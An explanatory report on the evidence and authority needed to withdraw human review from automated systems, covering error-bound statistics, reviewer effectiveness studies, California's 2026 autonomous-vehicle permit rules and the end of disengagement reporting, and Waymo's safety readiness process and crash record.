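# Removing Human Review From an Automated Process: What Evidence Is Required and Who Decides

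## What a human review step does and how it is withdrawn

In human review, a person checks what an automated process produces. Organisations use it in medical imaging, welfare administration, software engineering and the testing of driverless cars, often from the day they introduce the automation. Many later cut it back or end it because reviewers cost money, slow the work down or seem to change very little. They then have to settle how much evidence is enough to justify this and who has the authority to decide.

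A human review step is a point where a person must check an automated result and can change or stop it. Sending a clerk a copy of every decision does not count if the clerk cannot change any of them, nor does having a manager who could intervene but has no duty to look. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, gives a similar definition in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), which requires that at least one person monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and is able to intervene. The EDPS considers this oversight "meaningful" only if it improves the decisions. Some legal rights against automated decisions also depend on whether a person's involvement is meaningful.

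An online shop might handle 100,000 refund requests a year. Software compares each request with the order and proposes to pay or refuse. A clerk then checks the order and confirms or reverses the proposal. At two minutes a request, this review takes about 3,300 hours a year and delays refunds. A shop that wants to end this review would usually do so in stages.

| Stage | What the clerk sees | What becomes of a wrong decision |
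|---|---|---|
| Review before release | Every proposal, before any money moves | The clerk can stop it |
| Review after release | Every decision, once the shop has acted on it | The shop has to undo it |
| Sampling after release | A random share, say 5% | The clerk sees about one in 20 and estimates the rest |
| Exception review | Only requests that the software or a rule sends over | The clerk can stop it if it reaches the queue |
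| No review | Nothing | It stands unless a customer complains |

Shops can skip stages or combine them. Checking refunds after release instead of before is tolerable because the shop can usually correct a wrong one. That reason would not apply to a medicine the patient has already swallowed.

Exception review, in which a person handles only the hard cases, works only if those cases reach that person. The EDPS lists the belief that systems will hand over unusual cases among common false assumptions about oversight, since a system may register high uncertainty and still proceed unless its designers have built in a way to defer. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) uses a simulation of the US food-assistance programme to compare reviewing only the cases that an AI system flags with reviewing those cases and continuing ordinary review. When the system flagged 60% of the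 detectable errors, 17 jurisdictions brought their payment errors down to a target by reviewing flagged cases alone, and 25 did so with both kinds of review. When it flagged all the detectable errors, the counts were 21 and 27. Adding ordinary review to a system that caught 60% of detectable errors thus brought more jurisdictions to the target than relying only on a system that caught them all, because ordinary review also reaches cases that nobody has flagged.

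### The five parts of the decision

A decision to withdraw review has five parts. It helps to consider them separately, because an organisation can be careful about one and neglect another.

The evidence is what the shop knows about the software's errors, including how many cases someone checked, how they chose them, and how thoroughly they checked. The comparison is what the shop measures that record against. An error rate of 2% is good if the clerks get 4% wrong and bad if they get 1% wrong, and both figures depend on a reference standard, the answer the shop treats as correct when it counts errors. Sign-off is the formal approval required to remove the review step. In the shop, it might come from the head of customer service, who has an interest in the decision because she pays the clerks from her own budget. The fourth part is the human checks that remain, such as a monthly sample or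 a route for complaints. The last is the stop condition, a result or event named in advance that restores human review or halts the system, such as more than eight wrong refunds in a monthly sample of 400.

Regulators have published guidance on how to run a review step well. The UK Information Commissioner's Office, in its audit guidance *Human review*, expects organisations to document the sample size, the target accuracy and the tolerance around it, to log every override with its reasons, and to report the results to senior management. It also suggests returning to manual review if accuracy drops below the acceptable level. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) adds a fixed sampling rate, with 10% as its example, a second independent reviewer for high-stakes decisions, and the authority for operators to halt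 the whole system without fear of reprisal. Neither document sets a figure for the evidence that would justify ending a review step.

### What a clean record proves

If the clerks check 250 of the software's proposals and find no errors, the true error rate may still be above zero. If that rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent cases are all free of errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By the usual 95% convention, the largest rate compatible with an error-free record is the one that makes this chance 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives roughly *p* = 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this formula, for *n* above 30, to surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications.

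If the shop's clerks check 250 cases and find no errors, the error rate could still be as high as 1.2%, which is 1,200 wrong decisions a year. With 1,000 error-free cases, that upper bound falls to 0.3%, or 300 a year. A single error among the 250 would raise the bound from 1.2% to about 1.9%. To rule out an error rate above one in 10,000, the clerks would need to check 30,000 cases without finding an error.

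The formula assumes that the cases are independent and resemble those to come. If 200 of the 250 requests concern the same delayed parcel, the shop has much less evidence than 250 independent cases would provide. The formula also assumes that the clerks would have noticed an error. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises anyone who reads a report of "zero events" to ask how thorough the search was. If clerks notice only half of the errors, the upper bound on the true error rate after 250 clean cases is 2.4%, twice the nominal figure. The record also covers only one version of the software, so after an update the shop may have little evidence about the system it is running.

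### Showing that the software is no worse

The bound does not cover the clerks, who also make mistakes. To compare the system with the clerks, a shop could test for non-inferiority, a method used in drug trials. Non-inferiority is a statistical finding that the system is not worse than the clerks by more than a margin fixed in advance. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) explains the test in its draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025). The whole 95% confidence interval, which is the range of differences that the data leave plausible, has to lie on the acceptable side of the margin.

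Suppose the shop decides beforehand to accept an increase in the error rate of at most one percentage point. It sends 5,000 requests through the software and clerk together, and 5,000 through the software alone. The error rates are 2.0% and 2.3%, a difference of 0.3 points, with an interval from about −0.3 to +0.9. The software alone passes because the upper end is below 1. With 1,000 requests in each group and the same error rates, the interval would run from about −1.0 to +1.6, and the test would be inconclusive.

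Passing the test doesn't show that the margin was acceptable. Adding one percentage point to a 2% error rate allows 50% more errors, or up to 1,000 extra wrong decisions a year. No formula can determine whether that is acceptable. The EMA's earlier *Guideline on the choice of the non-inferiority margin* stated that no rule could cover every clinical situation and that each margin needed its own justification. Under the EMA draft, regulators still weigh benefit against risk after a successful test. Likewise, someone at the shop still has to sign off on the change, using the test result as evidence.

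Another weakness of the test is that sloppy work can help the software pass. Sloppy work makes the two arms of a trial look alike. In an ordinary trial this tends to hide a real advantage, so the sponsor has reason to be careful, but in a non-inferiority trial it produces the result that a sponsor hoping for a pass wants. If the shop tests only simple requests, or its auditors miss errors in both groups, the software gets closer to passing.

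### Agreement is not accuracy

Many organisations report concordance, the share of cases in which the system and a human reviewer reach the same decision, without ever establishing which decisions are correct. Concordance is easy to calculate because the reviewer's decisions are already on file, but it is also easy to misread.

Suppose the shop allows returns within 30 days of delivery, but the order screen shows only the purchase date, so the software and the clerk both count from the wrong date. Among 1,000 requests, both wrongly refuse 40 refunds for this reason. They disagree on ten other requests, and the clerk is right on six of them. Concordance is 99%, but the software has made 46 mistakes, so its accuracy is 95.4%. Comparing its decisions with the clerk's would miss 40 of those mistakes.

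Sending only the ten disagreements to a senior colleague would uncover six of the software's 46 errors. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned makers of medical tests against this practice in its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007). Two tests can agree and both be wrong, so an unbiased estimate requires using a real reference standard to check at least some of the cases on which they agree.

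Concordance can also fall when the software improves. If engineers correct the date in the software and the clerk goes on using the old one, concordance falls from 99% to 95% while the software's accuracy rises to 99.4%. Concordance can be high simply because one answer is much more common than the others. If clerks approve 95% of requests, a program that approves everything will agree with them 95% of the time but disagree on every refusal. For this reason the FDA discourages using overall agreement on its own. It also objects to any benchmark that incorporates the result of the test under evaluation. The shop's benchmark does this if its clerks saw the software's proposal before they decided.

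*When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) addresses the same difficulty in the allocation of donated kidneys. It scores its system against past human decisions but cautions that those decisions are not ground truth. It proposes that clinicians examine the system's 113 decision rules, which is far less work than auditing 21,574 individual organs. For each rule, the clinicians would choose whether to keep it, refer its cases back to people one at a time, or mark it for the opposite action. So far a language model has done an exploratory version of this audit, and a proper clinical audit is still needed. The proposal shows that a person can review the rules behind the decisions as well as the decisions themselves.

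### How much reviewers add

Besides cost, an argument for withdrawing human review is that reviewers tend to adopt a machine's answer once they see it, which psychologists call automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The suggestions were simulated, and 12 of the last 40 were wrong, so the figures do not apply directly to a clinic.

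Effects are much smaller in other settings. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants made their own identification before seeing advice, and could then change their answer. Members of the general public switched to wrong AI advice in 9.0% of cases, and cadets at the US military academy in 3.9%. These rates may be low partly because participants had to commit to an answer first. The cadets were no more willing than the public to accept correct advice, so better judgment alone does not explain their resistance.

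The design of the reviewer's job also affects whether they correct errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. A refund screen creates this condition if confirming takes one click but reversing requires a written explanation. Operators may also hold back from overriding a system for fear of the consequences if it turns out to have been right, according to the EDPS.

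Some reviewers approve almost everything. Users of Claude Code, a programming agent that by default used to ask permission before it acted, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to its developer, Anthropic, in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That rate alone is weak evidence of careless review, since most of the commands are probably harmless. Planting errors is the only way to tell whether reviewers would catch a bad command. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one prompt showed a plainly dangerous command. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time, and their rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check stopped 89% of the same commands.

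A review step adds protection only against errors that the reviewer catches and the automation misses. In that experiment, people caught six of the 116 dangerous commands that the automated check let through, or about 5%. Anthropic was testing its own product. The participants were not working on their own projects, and a developer with something to lose might look harder. The method is still sound, and any refund department could use it.

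*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports differences as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages in units of standard deviation. On average, the combinations did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better on its own (*g* = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07). Combining the two improved on people alone by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. In one experiment, the AI detected fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, people with 55%, and the two together with 69%. A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems, so the setting resembles a review step fairly closely.

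Those experiments mostly predate generative AI, but newer ones show similar results. In October 2026 the same researchers published *AutoAnalysis*, a meta-analysis that AI agents compile and update, with 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on generative systems. Human-AI combinations again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons that also measured the AI alone, the combinations did worse than the better of the two working alone (*g* = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). Excluding outlying experiments reduces the loss to −0.20. Results vary very widely between studies, and the tasks differ so much that a firm cannot use the average to judge the value of its own reviewers.

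Some recent results look more favourable to reviewers. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) found that an AI assistant made people who check court judgments 6.0% more accurate and over 25% faster. The baseline was the unassisted reviewer, so the study doesn't show whether adding a reviewer improves on the AI alone. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports a stronger result from more than 40,000 diagnoses. Groups that mixed doctors and AI models outperformed either kind alone, because the two make different errors. Pooling diagnoses differs from showing a tired clerk the machine's answer and asking for confirmation. If the result carries over to refunds, it favours having the clerk decide before seeing the machine's proposal, at least on a sample of cases.

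Vaccaro and colleagues themselves note that where rare errors are extremely costly, it may be worth keeping people who reduce their number, even if the AI is more accurate overall. Suppose that without review the software makes 1,000 small mistakes a year at $20 each, and ten times a year pays out $50,000 too much. These mistakes cost $520,000 in total. Clerks who introduce another 500 small mistakes but stop six of the ten large ones reduce the total to $230,000, although accuracy falls from 99.0% to 98.5%. A trial of 1,000 requests would have a 90% chance of containing no large mistakes, so the shop could run one, see none, and dismiss the clerks who were catching them.

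Whether reviewers catch such errors has to be tested. At Anthropic, people missed most of the planted commands, and they missed more as the session went on. If severe cases can be recognised by a feature such as a large sum, a rule can send them to a clerk, and exception review keeps most of the benefit of full review. The argument for checking everything is strongest for severe errors that nobody has thought to write a rule for.

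Review may also deter false claims and careless work. A customer may hesitate to invent a claim if they expect a person to read it, and a colleague may take more care over work that goes to a reviewer. Experiments that give everyone the same fixed set of cases cannot measure this effect. Neither can a trial that the shop runs while its clerks are still at work, because the people sending in requests still expect a check. Such a trial could measure the current error rate correctly and still underestimate the rate a month after the clerks have gone. Reviewing a random sample of requests would preserve some of the deterrent, provided nobody can predict which ones the shop will pick, and would also show whether false claims had begun to rise.

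## California's permits for cars with no driver and the dispute over disengagement counts

A company that tests a self-driving car on public roads usually keeps a person in the driver's seat to watch the traffic and take over if the car makes a mistake. This safety driver is a human reviewer who has only seconds to act. The refund shop could end its review whenever its managers agreed to, but a company in California needs a permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) before it can remove the safety driver.

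California's legislature allowed testing of autonomous cars with a driver in 2012, and the DMV issued rules for it in 2014. Rules for cars with no driver followed in April 2018. The DMV revised both sets of rules on 28 April 2026. The California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing for legislators, calls the revision the most significant update since 2018. It set minimum test mileages, required a safety case, and ended the annual count of disengagements, in which a test car's automated driving ends and the safety driver takes control. Outsiders had long used that count to compare companies, and the industry disliked it.

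### Three permits and two agencies

The first permit allows testing with a safety driver. Under California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026), a late draft of the revised rules, a company must first test its cars in controlled conditions that resemble the intended roads as closely as practicable, and must have "reasonably determined" that they are safe to operate there. It must also show that it could pay $5 million in damages. The adopted testing rules, in California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, also require safety drivers to have held a valid licence for three years without causing a crash that injured anyone, and the company trains these drivers itself.

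The second permit allows testing without a driver. A company with light-duty vehicles (up to 10,000 pounds) must first test them for 50,000 miles in autonomous mode with a safety driver. Those miles must be spread throughout the car's operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather and hours the system was designed for. The company then certifies that the car can drive there without a driver, that its design complies with traffic law, and that staff can monitor its status continuously over a communication link. It also gives the DMV its test mileage and a record of the past year's crashes, system failures and hard braking.

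The third permit, for deployment, lets the company operate outside a testing programme and charge customers. For a car with no driver, it requires another 50,000 miles with the driver's seat empty. Under the deployment rules, which the DMV adopted in a second *Order to Adopt*, the company certifies that it has tested the vehicles and "is satisfied" that they are safe. The DMV must approve a complete application if the testing satisfies it that the system poses no "unreasonable risk" of accident, death or injury. The law firm Covington points out that the rules do not define that phrase. The approval test also specifies no crash rate or comparison with human drivers, so officials must decide what to compare a car's record with.

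According to the California Assembly Transportation Committee, 36 companies held the first permit by June 2026, down from a peak of 58. Six had received the second, and three had received a deployment permit for cars with no human driver.

Some human checking continues after the last permit. When a driverless car meets a situation it cannot handle, a remote assistant can advise it or give it a new goal, but the car still does the driving. This is exception review, and it depends on the car detecting that it needs help. The DMV proposed licensing each remote assistant but dropped the idea after objections. Remote drivers, who can steer and brake from a distance, do need their own permits.

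The DMV decides whether a car may drive without a person in it, but a second agency, the California Public Utilities Commission, regulates passenger services and decides whether a company may run a commercial robotaxi service. The commission allowed the robotaxi company Cruise to expand to round-the-clock commercial service in August 2023. According to Covington, the 2026 rules leave the commission's requirements unchanged.

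Cities have much less say. In January 2023, San Francisco's county transportation authority asked the commission to reject a request by Waymo, another robotaxi company, to operate commercially throughout the city. It cited emergency calls about cars that had blocked traffic, some for hours. Under the DMV's rules, companies must tell local authorities where and when their cars will operate but do not need local consent.

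### What 50,000 miles can show

The company must report any crashes that happened during the 50,000 miles, but the rules do not require those miles to be free of crashes. Even a perfect record over that distance would provide almost no evidence about the risk of death, because deaths are so rare per mile driven.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), two researchers at the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, concluded in *Driving to Safety* that driverless cars would have to cover millions and perhaps billions of miles to demonstrate their reliability. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an article on their report, gives the best-known figure, 275 million miles. A driverless fleet would have to drive that far without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers in the United States, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles.

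The arithmetic is the same as for the shop's error-free refunds, with miles in place of requests. Three divided by the human death rate, 0.0000000109 per mile, gives a requirement of 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would take twelve and a half years to drive that far. One death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

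That is the least demanding version of the test, since it requires only a rate no worse than the human one. Measuring a death rate to within 20% takes about 96 deaths. A fleet as safe as human drivers would have to drive 8.8 billion miles before that many deaths occurred.

Showing that a fleet is safe takes less driving when the measure is a less severe event, because such events happen more often. Fortune (2016) reported 2.29 million injuries on US roads in 2013, over three trillion miles, or about 76 per 100 million miles. By the same formula, a fleet would need 3.9 million injury-free miles to show that it matched that rate. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, the safety engineer Peter Bishop (2016) argued that crashes are the better measure because seat belts and airbags, which driverless cars will still have, stop many crashes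 from killing anyone. He read a requirement of roughly a million miles from a graph in the RAND report.

| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Event-free miles needed to match it | Multiple of 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 5,500 |
| Injury | about 76 | 3.9 million | 79 |
| Crash | about 300, as Bishop's reading implies | about 1 million | 20 |

Bishop's shortcut assumes that a driverless car's crashes are about as deadly as a human driver's. A system might have fewer minor collisions than human drivers but still fail badly in some rare situation, so counting crashes would make it look safer than it is.

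After 50,000 miles without a crash, a car's true rate could still be as high as one crash every 16,700 miles, which is not much more than an American motorist typically drives in a year. The record does help rule out very bad systems, because a car that crashes every 10,000 miles on average has less than a 1% chance of driving 50,000 miles without a crash. But the chance is 61% for a car that crashes every 100,000 miles and 86% for one that matches the human rate in the table. A clean record does little to distinguish a car as good as a human driver from one that crashes about three times as often.

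The first 50,000 miles are even weaker evidence because a safety driver was there to prevent crashes. They test the car and the driver together, much as the shop's payout record measures the software and the clerk together. The second 50,000 test the car alone, but by then the company is already running it on public roads without a driver.

The DMV barred heavy-duty vehicles from its programme until 2026. They now need 500,000 miles at each stage, up to 400,000 of which may come from comparable roads in other states. A million crash-free miles over the two stages would rule out a rate above one crash per 330,000 miles. This is about the human crash rate in the table, but the table describes ordinary traffic, and half of the truck's miles would again have a safety driver on board.

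No company could realistically meet RAND's standard before removing its drivers. In a RAND statement that Fortune quoted in 2016, Susan Paddock said that no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles, and that even 10 million would not support statistical conclusions. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, by the Assembly committee's figures, which is still less than a quarter of the 275 million that RAND's standard requires. Fleets reach such distances only once they are in service. Kalra and Paddock therefore called for new testing methods and for regulation that can adapt as evidence comes in. A regulator that has to decide earlier needs to judge safety by some event that happens far more often than a crash.

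### The disengagement count

California had been collecting reports of disengagements since 2014. Under the old rules, a disengagement was any deactivation of autonomous mode because the technology had failed or because safety required the test driver to take immediate manual control. Each company with a testing permit reported its disengagements once a year, along with its mileage and each event's location, conditions and cause. The last of these reports cover the year to 30 November 2025, when companies drove more than 9 million test miles, nearly half of them with no driver.

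News coverage of the annual release often ranked companies by their miles divided by their disengagements. That ratio depends at least as much on how a company runs its tests as on how far its cars can go without help.

Suppose a test car encounters 40 doubtful situations in 100,000 miles, four of which would end in a crash if no one took over. A cautious safety driver takes over in all 40, and the company reports 2,500 miles per disengagement. Another driver in the same car waits to see what it will do and takes over only ten times, so the company reports 10,000 miles. In a third case, the driver takes over all 40 times, but the company's engineers replay the takeovers, decide that safety required only four of them, and report 25,000 miles. The car is equally good in all three cases. The company that reports every cautious takeover gets the worst score, and a safety driver who knows that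 companies are ranked by this score has a reason to hesitate before taking over.

Differences in routes also distort the comparison. A car on wide suburban roads meets fewer doubtful situations per mile than one in a crowded city centre, so a company can improve its score by choosing easier streets. It can also do its hardest testing on private roads, in other states or in simulation, which the reports left out. The DMV noted these exclusions when it released the final set of reports in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026). It also said that the reports "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies" and are meant to give insight into each permit holder's operations.

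The argument for the count is that the public had nothing else like it. Crash reports recorded the occasions when the car and the safety driver both failed. Only the disengagement reports recorded how often a person had to step in, which anyone would want to know before removing that person. Takeovers are also frequent enough to give a rough estimate of their rate. A car with one every 2,500 miles would have about 20 in 50,000 miles, but would probably have no crashes over that distance. If a company kept its routes and its instructions to drivers constant, a falling rate would be evidence of improvement. The reports were much better suited to following one company over time than to ranking several.

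The disengagement reports covered only testing. A company with a deployment permit did not have to report disengagements, so the public record of them stopped when the cars began to carry large numbers of passengers.

### What replaced the count

The California DMV abolished disengagement reports in its 2026 revision of the rules. Its *Final Statement of Reasons*, which justifies the new rules, explains that the reports included precautionary and routine takeovers and "did not provide meaningful safety insights". The industry had collectively opposed expanding the reports and argued that other measures were more closely connected with safety. The department agreed and adopted a narrower measure that commenters had recommended. Companies now report several kinds of event.

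| Report | What a company must report | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| System failure | A malfunction keeps the system from driving reliably and the test driver takes over | Testing with a driver, and deployment |
| Immobilisation | A driverless car stops in a traffic lane, cannot continue, and needs retrieval or a human driver, on the spot or remote | Driverless testing and deployment |
| Hard braking | The car loses at least 3 metres per second of speed (about 7 mph), braking harder than 5 m/s² for half a second or more, where the limit is 35 mph or higher | Testing with or without a driver |
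| Crashes and mileage | Every crash that federal rules require it to report, and all miles driven | Testing and deployment |

The hard-braking report addresses the complaint that companies decided for themselves what to count, because a sensor can measure whether an event meets the definition. The committee's paper links hard braking to rear-end collisions, which made up 58% of the autonomous vehicle crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022. But the 35 mph threshold leaves out slower city streets, and the DMV dropped a proposal to make companies explain the cause of each braking event when they apply for a permit.

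The system-failure report is harder to defend as a replacement. The old definition covered both failures of the technology and takeovers that safety required. The new one drops takeovers in which nothing malfunctioned. Suppose a car's sensors and computers are all working, but it misjudges a cyclist and the safety driver brakes in time. The company could report this as a system failure, since the definition extends to "degraded" performance, or it could decide that nothing malfunctioned and report nothing. If it reports nothing, the record omits an automation error that the safety driver caught, and the case for keeping a safety driver depends on such errors.

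The industry reasonably objected that counting precautionary takeovers penalises caution. But the DMV could have required companies to report these takeovers separately and to state their instructions to drivers. That would have met much of the objection and kept the information.

The new reports are a clear improvement in another respect, because they continue after deployment. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic signals, and Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes. Before the revision, the DMV learned of such stoppages only from news reports and social media, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee. Companies must now report how long each car was immobilised, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, and whether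 others from the same fleet stopped at the same time.

The last item matters because the mileage formulas treat every mile as an independent trial, but one power cut can stop hundreds of cars running the same software. It can also overwhelm the remote staff, who are the main remaining human check. The new definition may still miss many such stops, because a car that eventually moves off by itself, or on a remote assistant's advice, didn't need a human driver.

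### What the DMV asks of a safety case

Since 50,000 miles prove so little, most of the weight falls on the safety case. The DMV defines this as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the automated driving system does not pose an unreasonable risk. Companies must submit one for every permit, including the first. It has to cover five areas:

- functional safety, which concerns what happens when a part fails
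- safety of the intended function, which concerns hazards that arise when every part works as designed
- artificial intelligence safety
- cybersecurity
- operational safety

The rules also list 14 elements, and the company must address each one or explain why it left it out. For testing, it should describe how its methods cover both the dangerous situations its engineers know about and those they have not yet thought of. It must give the average and longest delays on the link between the car and the remote assistant, and describe how it tested that the service still works with those delays. It must also give examples of safety incidents that its management system detected and describe how the company responded.

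Unlike mileage, a good safety case can include simulations and test-track trials of events too rare to meet in 50,000 miles, such as a child running out from behind a bus, and it can examine how the car behaves when a sensor fails. This is close to what Kalra and Paddock had in mind when they asked for new methods. But the company chooses the evidence and builds the argument, so the value of a safety case depends on how hard someone else tries to find the gaps in it.

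The California DMV gave itself limited means of reviewing a company's safety case. Companies must submit a "comprehensive description" of the safety case and its evidence, but not all the evidence itself, which the department considered potentially too technical and voluminous. The department recognises no single safety standard and asks each company to name the standards and methods it used. It can request more information and may, but need not, bring in outside experts, who must keep what they see confidential.

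Covington reports that some commenters objected that the DMV's requirements are broader than the industry's own definitions of a safety case, and that the DMV rejected these objections. The firm notes that federal regulators, by contrast, have for nearly a decade only invited companies to submit voluntary self-assessments, which the regulators do not approve or comment on.

The safety case can also go out of date. The DMV proposed that companies send in a revised version within ten business days of any material change, then withdrew the proposal after commenters called "material" unclear and the duty burdensome. A company with a deployment permit must seek approval again when it makes any of seven changes, including entering a new area, using a new type of road, adding a vehicle model, and raising the top speed by more than 15 mph. If its vehicles are light-duty, it must also drive at least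 another 25,000 test miles. Software updates are not among the seven changes, and companies must certify that they will update the software whenever safety requires it. A car on the road may therefore run a later version of the software than the one whose record the DMV examined.

### Putting the driver back

Until 2026 the DMV's only formal powers over a permit holder were to suspend or revoke the permit. It could request milder measures but not order them. In August 2023, for example, Cruise agreed to the department's request to halve its fleet, two months before losing its permit. The new rules let the department restrict the number of cars and where, when and in what weather they operate. The department can also require a test driver or support staff in the vehicle, which restores human review without ending the service.

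The DMV had already used an ordinary permit decision to bring back a safety driver. In October 2021, a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign. Federal investigators found that tiny rounding errors had caused a diagnostic check to indicate falsely that the car had lost its position. The automated system shut down, and the car crashed within 2.5 seconds. The DMV withdrew the company's permit, then reinstated it in late 2022 with a requirement for a safety driver.

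The DMV normally gives 30 days' notice before it restricts, suspends or revokes a deployment permit. It can act at once if it finds an "imminent hazard" (a substantial likelihood of severe injury before an investigation could finish) or if the company has misrepresented safety information. It can also immediately suspend cars affected by an open federal recall of the driving system. A company can ask for a hearing, but an immediate order stays in force in the meantime. To have a restriction lifted, the company must give the DMV satisfactory data on how it has dealt with the problem.

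A recall is close to a stop condition because the rules name it in advance, but the DMV may still choose not to act on it. Companies must now report crashes, system failures and immobilised cars, but the rules set no number of these that automatically requires a driver to return to the car. The DMV must therefore decide how many are too many after they have happened.

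## How Waymo, Cruise and Tesla decided to take the safety driver out

A permit lets a company run cars with nobody at the wheel, but people inside the company still have to decide that the cars are ready. Waymo has published a fairly detailed account of how it decides. The best evidence about Cruise's judgement comes from an investigation after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Tesla announced the removal of its safety drivers in social media posts.

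### Waymo's readiness review

Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, first sent a car onto public roads with no driver available in 2015. It opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By then its cars had covered over 20 million miles, most of them with a trained operator in the driver's seat, according to *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020). In *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), the company committed to delaying any step until it had established that it was ready.

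*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle et al., 2025), written by nine Waymo employees, sets out the twelve criteria that the company applies to each new release. This review covers new cities and new vehicle models. According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025), it also covers software updates that affect safety. In California, these updates do not by themselves require a new deployment approval.

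Several criteria concern process, such as whether engineers have dealt with known faults and security weaknesses. Others concern the driving itself.

| Criterion | What Waymo measures | What it compares the result with |
|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | How the car copes with conflicts that other road users start | A model of an unimpaired driver whose eyes are on the conflict |
| Predicted collision risk | Crashes per million miles at each level of severity | A rate derived from human crashes |
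| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slowing, and cars that staff have to retrieve | Target rates that Waymo sets |
| Rules of the road | Violations per mile, or successes per encounter | Minimum scores and targets that Waymo sets |

The predicted crash rate combines real events with counterfactual simulations, which replay an event with something changed. If a safety driver braked for a cyclist, for example, engineers can simulate what the car would have done alone. They learn more from this than from counting the takeover as a disengagement, but the result's accuracy depends on how realistically the simulated cyclist behaves.

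The decision passes through three levels. The owner of each evaluation method writes a report on the release. A steering committee of senior technical and managerial staff reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation. A Safety Board, which has already approved the targets, then makes the final decision. It weighs the criteria together without a formula, so a release that misses one target does not automatically fail. Favarò and colleagues say that a single event can still block a launch or restrict a service already running, and that both have happened.

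The board also decides how far an approval extends. It could approve a release for light fog but not dense fog, introduce it to part of the fleet first, cap the total mileage, and allot fewer of those miles to a city with heavier rain. A mileage cap limits the harm if the prediction is wrong. State approval has geographical limits too. Waymo attached a map of the area and conditions that the DMV had approved on 21 November 2025 to a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission.

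Favarò and colleagues leave out the numerical targets, arguing that industry and regulators first need to agree on what to measure. Outsiders can therefore see who decides at Waymo and what they look at, but not how strict they are.

### What Waymo's crash record shows

On its Safety Impact page, Waymo compares 271.3 million driverless miles, driven up to June 2026 in and around five cities, with human driving in the same areas. The human benchmark uses police-recorded crashes and official mileage estimates, and it excludes freeways. Waymo adjusts the benchmark to reflect the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and raises the human rate for injury crashes because about 32% of them are not reported to the police.

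| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference | Waymo's crashes, and the number the benchmark predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% | about 3, against 58 |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% | about 183, against 1,024 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% | about 80, against 437 |

The first result is based on about three crashes. At 95% confidence, the true average could be as high as almost nine, which is still far below 58. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the reduction in the second result would still be about 74%. Waymo does not report deaths separately because it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant comparison. Its total is just short of the 275 million miles that RAND calculated a fleet with no deaths would need.

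The figures also combine many versions of the software. Waymo's mileage has grown so fast that recent versions account for most of it, but the total does not measure the current version alone.

Waymo's own researchers developed the method in peer-reviewed papers, including *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covered 56.7 million miles. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is the main independent check. It is a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded US research group. The study's researchers read the crash reports that companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024,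 Waymo's rate of crashes that met this standard was 68% below the human rate.

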